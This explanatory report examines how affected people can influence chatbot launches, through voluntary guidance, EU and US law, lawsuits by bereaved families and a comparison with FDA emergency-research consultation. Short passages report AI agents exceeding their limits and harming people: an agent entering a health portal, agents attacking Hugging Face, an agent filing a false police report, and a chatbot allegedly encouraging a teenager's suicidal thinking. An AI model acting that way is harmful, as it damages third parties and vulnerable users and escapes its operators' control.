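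The summary of the guidance gives fairly little detail on pay. It recommends that companies budget enough for meetings, including interpreters and a convenient venue, and help participants with the paperwork for a stipend. It also recommends financial and social protection for people from marginalised groups before the work begins, but it doesn't set a rate of pay. A company could reduce the pressure on participants to agree by promising in writing at the start to pay them in full, whatever they say and even if they leave early.

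The advice on timing is that, before recruiting anyone, a company should decide why it wants the consultation and what it may do with the findings. It should also research harms that other people have described, so that participants do not have to keep retelling painful experiences. Partnership on AI calls the exhaustion from such retelling "participation fatigue". Companies are also advised to adjust deadlines to suit participants. That is sensible for a patients' group whose members are often ill, but it conflicts with a fixed launch date. A company that agreed to it would have to decide in advance whether to delay the launch or hold participants to the deadline.

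Reporting back is probably the most useful requirement. Partnership on AI wants companies to tell participants throughout the process what they have learned, how they will use it and what they will not act on. OpenAI's 2025 study fell short of this. A two-page reply listing each main objection, the company's decision and its reason would take very little work. It would also have made it harder for the company in the interviews to ask for a different answer, because the participants would have known their first answer.

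The guidance touches on release by recommending that companies have a process for deciding what to do if participants identify clear and direct harm to the public. The options may include withdrawing from the project. But the company runs that process, and Partnership on AI concedes that fully empowering participants "may not be an option". The advice is also voluntary, so although it will help companies that already intend to listen, those that want a favourable quotation for their launch can ignore it.

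## Does the law give affected people a say?

Unlike Partnership on AI's guidance, a law could require developers to seek people's views before a launch. It could also set safety rules that apply whether or not the developer has consulted anyone, or let people sue if a chatbot harms them. In Europe and the United States, the laws that apply to chatbots are mostly safety rules and rights to sue. Duties to consult are rarer, and companies can often avoid them.

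### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. The assessment must name the groups the system is likely to affect, the harm it could do them, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs.

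Most chatbots fall outside this duty. Article 27 applies only to systems meant for certain listed purposes, such as deciding who gets public benefits. A welfare office that used a chatbot to evaluate claims would need an assessment, but OpenAI does not need one to offer ChatGPT for general conversation. The duty also falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on its developer. A hospital might reject a chatbot after assessing it, but the developer would already have released it.

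Even a welfare office that must carry out an assessment does not have to speak to any claimants. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* states that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups "where appropriate". A recital explains the purpose of an EU law but creates no duty of its own.

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a stronger version of the law, which required all but small and medium-sized organisations to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and to give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. AWO (2023), a data rights consultancy, argued in a legal opinion during the negotiations that existing data protection assessments could not replace the assessment in the draft, partly because they are not compulsory in some cases where AI puts people's rights at significant risk. The final law kept the new assessment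 but dropped the duty to involve anyone.

Several groups have tried to restore a say for affected people through guidance. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) argues that affected groups and experts should discuss the risks together, and that the organisation should document the discussion so that others can review it. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, asked for public consultation on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must supply for Article 27 assessments. *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory procedure to use until an official template exists. The questionnaire could at least ask each organisation whom it consulted and, if nobody, why not.

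The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest.

### Seeking the views of people whose data a company uses

EU data protection law is firmer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation must assess any planned use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk before that use begins. Article 35(9) adds that "where appropriate" the organisation "shall seek the views" of those people or their representatives, although it may protect its commercial interests and security. A chatbot that stored users' conversations about suicide would very probably need such an assessment.

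The company is the first to judge whether consultation is appropriate. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities advised companies to record their reasons if they decided not to consult people or went against their views. But a company does not have to publish the assessment, so a patients' group may never learn that a developer considered consulting it and decided not to.

Article 35(9) also concerns the people whose data a company uses, who may not be the people its chatbot harms. If the GDPR had applied to Scatter Lab, the company would have had to consider consulting the former partners whose messages it used for Lee Luda, but not lesbians whom Luda might insult, unless it also held their data.

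### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society organisations, joined the drafting process in September 2024. Independent experts wrote three drafts, took comments on them, and finished the code in July 2025. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, and some campaigners complained that this gave companies better access.

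Civil society therefore had a chance to influence rules that many future launches would have to follow. This is more efficient than commenting on one launch at a time, but most participants were organisations with the staff to read long drafts. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and concentrates on very large dangers, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI. It lists community consultations as one way to gather information about a risk, alongside methods such as literature reviews, but a developer can follow the code without consulting communities.

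New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will give Europeans a better chance of compensation because they treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. People can claim even if they never bought the product, which helps indirect stakeholders, but they can claim only after the product has injured them.

### State laws on companion chatbots

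California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must have a published procedure for stopping their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and referring users in danger to crisis services. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

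Anyone injured by a violation can sue to stop it and to recover their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders, but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

Neither law requires a company to consult anyone before a launch. Affected people had their say while legislators were writing the rules. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, testified in favour of SB 243. Her testimony could influence every companion chatbot in California, a wider reach than a seat on one company's panel would have given her.

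Legislators, like developers, can forget a group. The procedure SB 243 requires does not mention eating disorders. A stricter Californian bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage various kinds of harm, including disordered eating. This would have set a condition for release, but companies would not have had to ask children or parents whether their chatbots met it. The governor vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots.

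### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on the release of advanced AI models, but by December 2026 it had three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would check models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
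| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | The model would have to meet government standards |

All three would shift some of the release decision to officials and technical evaluators, much as Jackson wanted after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. But none of the roles that Hashim and colleagues describe goes to the people at risk.

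Those people might still get a hearing through ordinary administrative law. When a US agency makes binding rules, it normally has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone, and respond to the important ones. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. If the new regulator set its safety standards this way, an eating disorders charity could ask for a test of diet advice and would be entitled to a reasoned answer, a right that no developer's advisory council has. But the charity would have no right to comment on each model unless Congress added one. The bills are also mainly about catastrophic dangers, so the regulator might consider diet advice outside its job.

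The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help people such as the Australians whose health portal an OpenAI agent entered. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

State laws might be more useful to affected people in the meantime, so it matters whether Congress overrides them. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

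### Families in court

Bereaved parents can sue a company whether or not it invites their views. The company must then answer their claims, and a court can order it to hand over internal documents, which an advisory council cannot do. For many families, a lawsuit is the first time a developer has had to respond to them.

Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared the families a trial but left the main legal questions undecided and the public without the evidence a trial would have produced.

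By then Character.AI had changed its product considerably. It added a pop-up about a suicide helpline around the time Garcia sued, and later a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was a release decision, because it changed who could use the product. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, and Congress was also considering a ban.

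The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. A week later the company announced parental controls, which it introduced at the end of September. The timing suggests that the suit at least sped up their release, although OpenAI was already consulting experts about such controls. In court, the company denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

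Many more people have sued since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints from two days in October 2026. Four came from people who said that OpenAI's products had harmed them or a relative, one was a proposed class action over children's data, and eight came from state attorneys general. California's courts are handling many of the private cases together. These cases, which numbered 33 by 1 December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026), are still pending.

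One of the October cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that ChatGPT had convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for words about suicide might miss a conversation like that. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, accuses OpenAI of negligence. The Habibs can bring their case in San Francisco even though they can't vote in American elections.

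The attorneys general can ask for more than a family usually can. They accuse OpenAI mainly of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values. Florida sued separately in June. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, it asked the judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors. That order would presumably end ChatGPT for Teens, at least in Florida.

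Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. After the state filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The company did not say it paused because of the lawsuit, and it had other reasons to do so, including the attacks its own agents had carried out that summer.

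Lawsuits are a poor substitute for consultation because they usually come after someone has been harmed. They also favour people whose harm is easy to prove. A family with a complete chat log has a much better case than a woman who relapsed into an eating disorder after months of a chatbot's small comments about food, and a religious minority that a chatbot insults may have no case at all. But the threat of a lawsuit can influence later launches, because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to ask what a feature might do to a suicidal teenager.

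### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Unlike the families, they are trying to prevent future harm as well as respond to past harm.

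Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law that lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. It says that the companies cannot reliably control their systems, citing the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not discover until days later, and a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger of human extinction.

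To sue under this law, the non-profits must show that they have lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. This argument is plausible, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. Because the test is their own loss, the non-profits do not have to show that the people they hope to protect chose them or agree with them, and many people who rely on chatbots would surely oppose a freeze.

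The remedy will be harder to win. A judge would have to halt much of an industry because of dangers that experts disagree about, and the companies can argue that Congress should make that decision. The suit was only three weeks old in early December. Its best argument against waiting for harm comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The complaint quotes the company as warning that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. If that happened, a right to compensation would be worth very little.

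### Emergency research without individual consent

American medicine has a much stronger duty to consult than anything in chatbot law. Doctors sometimes need to test treatments on people who are unconscious after a car crash or a cardiac arrest. These patients cannot consent, and there is often no time to find a relative. Since 1996, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed such research under strict conditions.

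The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer each participant a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also be unable to identify likely participants in advance and ask them. An ethics board, with at least one member from outside the institution, has to approve the study. Before it starts, researchers must do two separate things:

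- consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which its patients will come
- tell those communities publicly about the plans, risks and expected benefits.

An independent committee then monitors the results. Researchers must keep trying to reach a relative who can consent or object, and publish the results afterwards. If an ethics board refuses the study for not meeting the conditions, the sponsor must tell the FDA and any other board reviewing the same or a very similar study.

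The ethics board must consider what the communities say and can change or reject the study, but the communities have no veto. The board can approve a study that some people oppose. Researchers sometimes let individuals opt out beforehand, for example by wearing a bracelet.

This procedure has made some valuable research possible. In a trial published in 2012, paramedics treated people having prolonged seizures with either an injection into a muscle or the usual drug into a vein. When they reached hospital, 73 per cent of patients given the muscle injection had stopped seizing, compared with 63 per cent of those given the usual drug.

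Consultation does not guarantee a good study. A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, enrolled about 700 injured patients between 2003 and 2006. Critics objected that some patients kept receiving it in hospital, where donated blood was available. About 13 per cent of the PolyHeme group died within 30 days, compared with about 10 per cent of the other patients, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA did not approve the product. The communities consulted could not have known the outcome, but with better information, more of them might have questioned the hospital stage.

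### What would carry over to chatbots

The rule's most useful feature is that a study cannot start until someone outside the research team confirms that the consultation took place. A similar law for chatbots could require an independent board to check, before launch, that the developer had consulted the people most at risk and answered their main objections. Under such a law, OpenAI could not have met the requirement by briefing its well-being council on adult mode after deciding to go ahead with it.

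The duty to report refusals would also help, because a developer that kept convening panels until one approved a feature would have to tell each new panel about the earlier refusals. Publishing results after a launch would let the people it consulted see whether their fears were justified.

Consultation for ambulance trials is a poor model for chatbots in other ways. An ambulance trial takes place in particular towns, so researchers know where to hold a meeting, while people with eating disorders who might use ChatGPT live all over the world. A trial also follows a fixed plan for months or years, but chatbots change often, so a law would have to list the changes that require a new consultation.

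Consent also differs, because the medical rule exists for unconscious patients, who cannot consent, whereas an adult can usually decide whether to try a chatbot. The comparison is closer for indirect stakeholders, who have no such choice. But the rule would not permit an experiment on them, because it requires a prospect of direct benefit for each participant, and someone whom a chatbot insults in another person's conversation does not benefit. Applied strictly, that condition would prohibit most newspapers as well as almost any widely used chatbot.

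A narrower law would be more realistic. It could apply to chatbots offered as mental health support, companion chatbots for minors, and large experiments on users in distress. The developer would start with a limited trial, which an independent committee could stop if too many people were harmed. Developers could still make urgent safety fixes without waiting, just as doctors may give an unconscious patient an established treatment without consulting the community.
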